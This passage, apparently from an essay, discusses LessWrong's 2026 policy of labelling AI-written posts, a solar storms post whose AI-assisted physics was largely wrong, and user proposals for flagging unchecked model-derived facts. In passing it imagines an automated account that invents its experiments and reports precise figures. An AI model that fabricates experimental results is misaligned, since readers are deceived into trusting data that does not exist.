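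A LessWrong post on solar storms is a real example of the first case. Its author had used AI for research, and moderators had selected the post for special promotion. Another user later showed it to an expert and reported that "The plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong." One moderator came to think the post had more errors than he would have liked, but that its main point was still sound and critics were wrong to focus on the AI research. The 2026 policy covers only the words of a post, so it wouldn't have required a block if the author wrote the text.

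The same gap appears with the four strangers. The bluffer tested nothing, but he gets no label because he writes his own post. If the specialist has a model turn her notes into an article, she gets the same label as the automated account that invented its experiments. The label is still useful for the automated account, because a reader who sees "~Entirely AI Written" above precise figures from an unknown author has good reason to ask for the data before trusting them.

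One LessWrong user suggested marking facts that came from a model and that nobody had independently checked, even if a person wrote the sentence. Another replied that people had always relied on poor sources, and that the author was still at fault for not checking. A third proposed that authors should be able to defend each claim without a model's help. Readers could test this in the comments if they ask for something a chatbot can't supply, such as the raw results.
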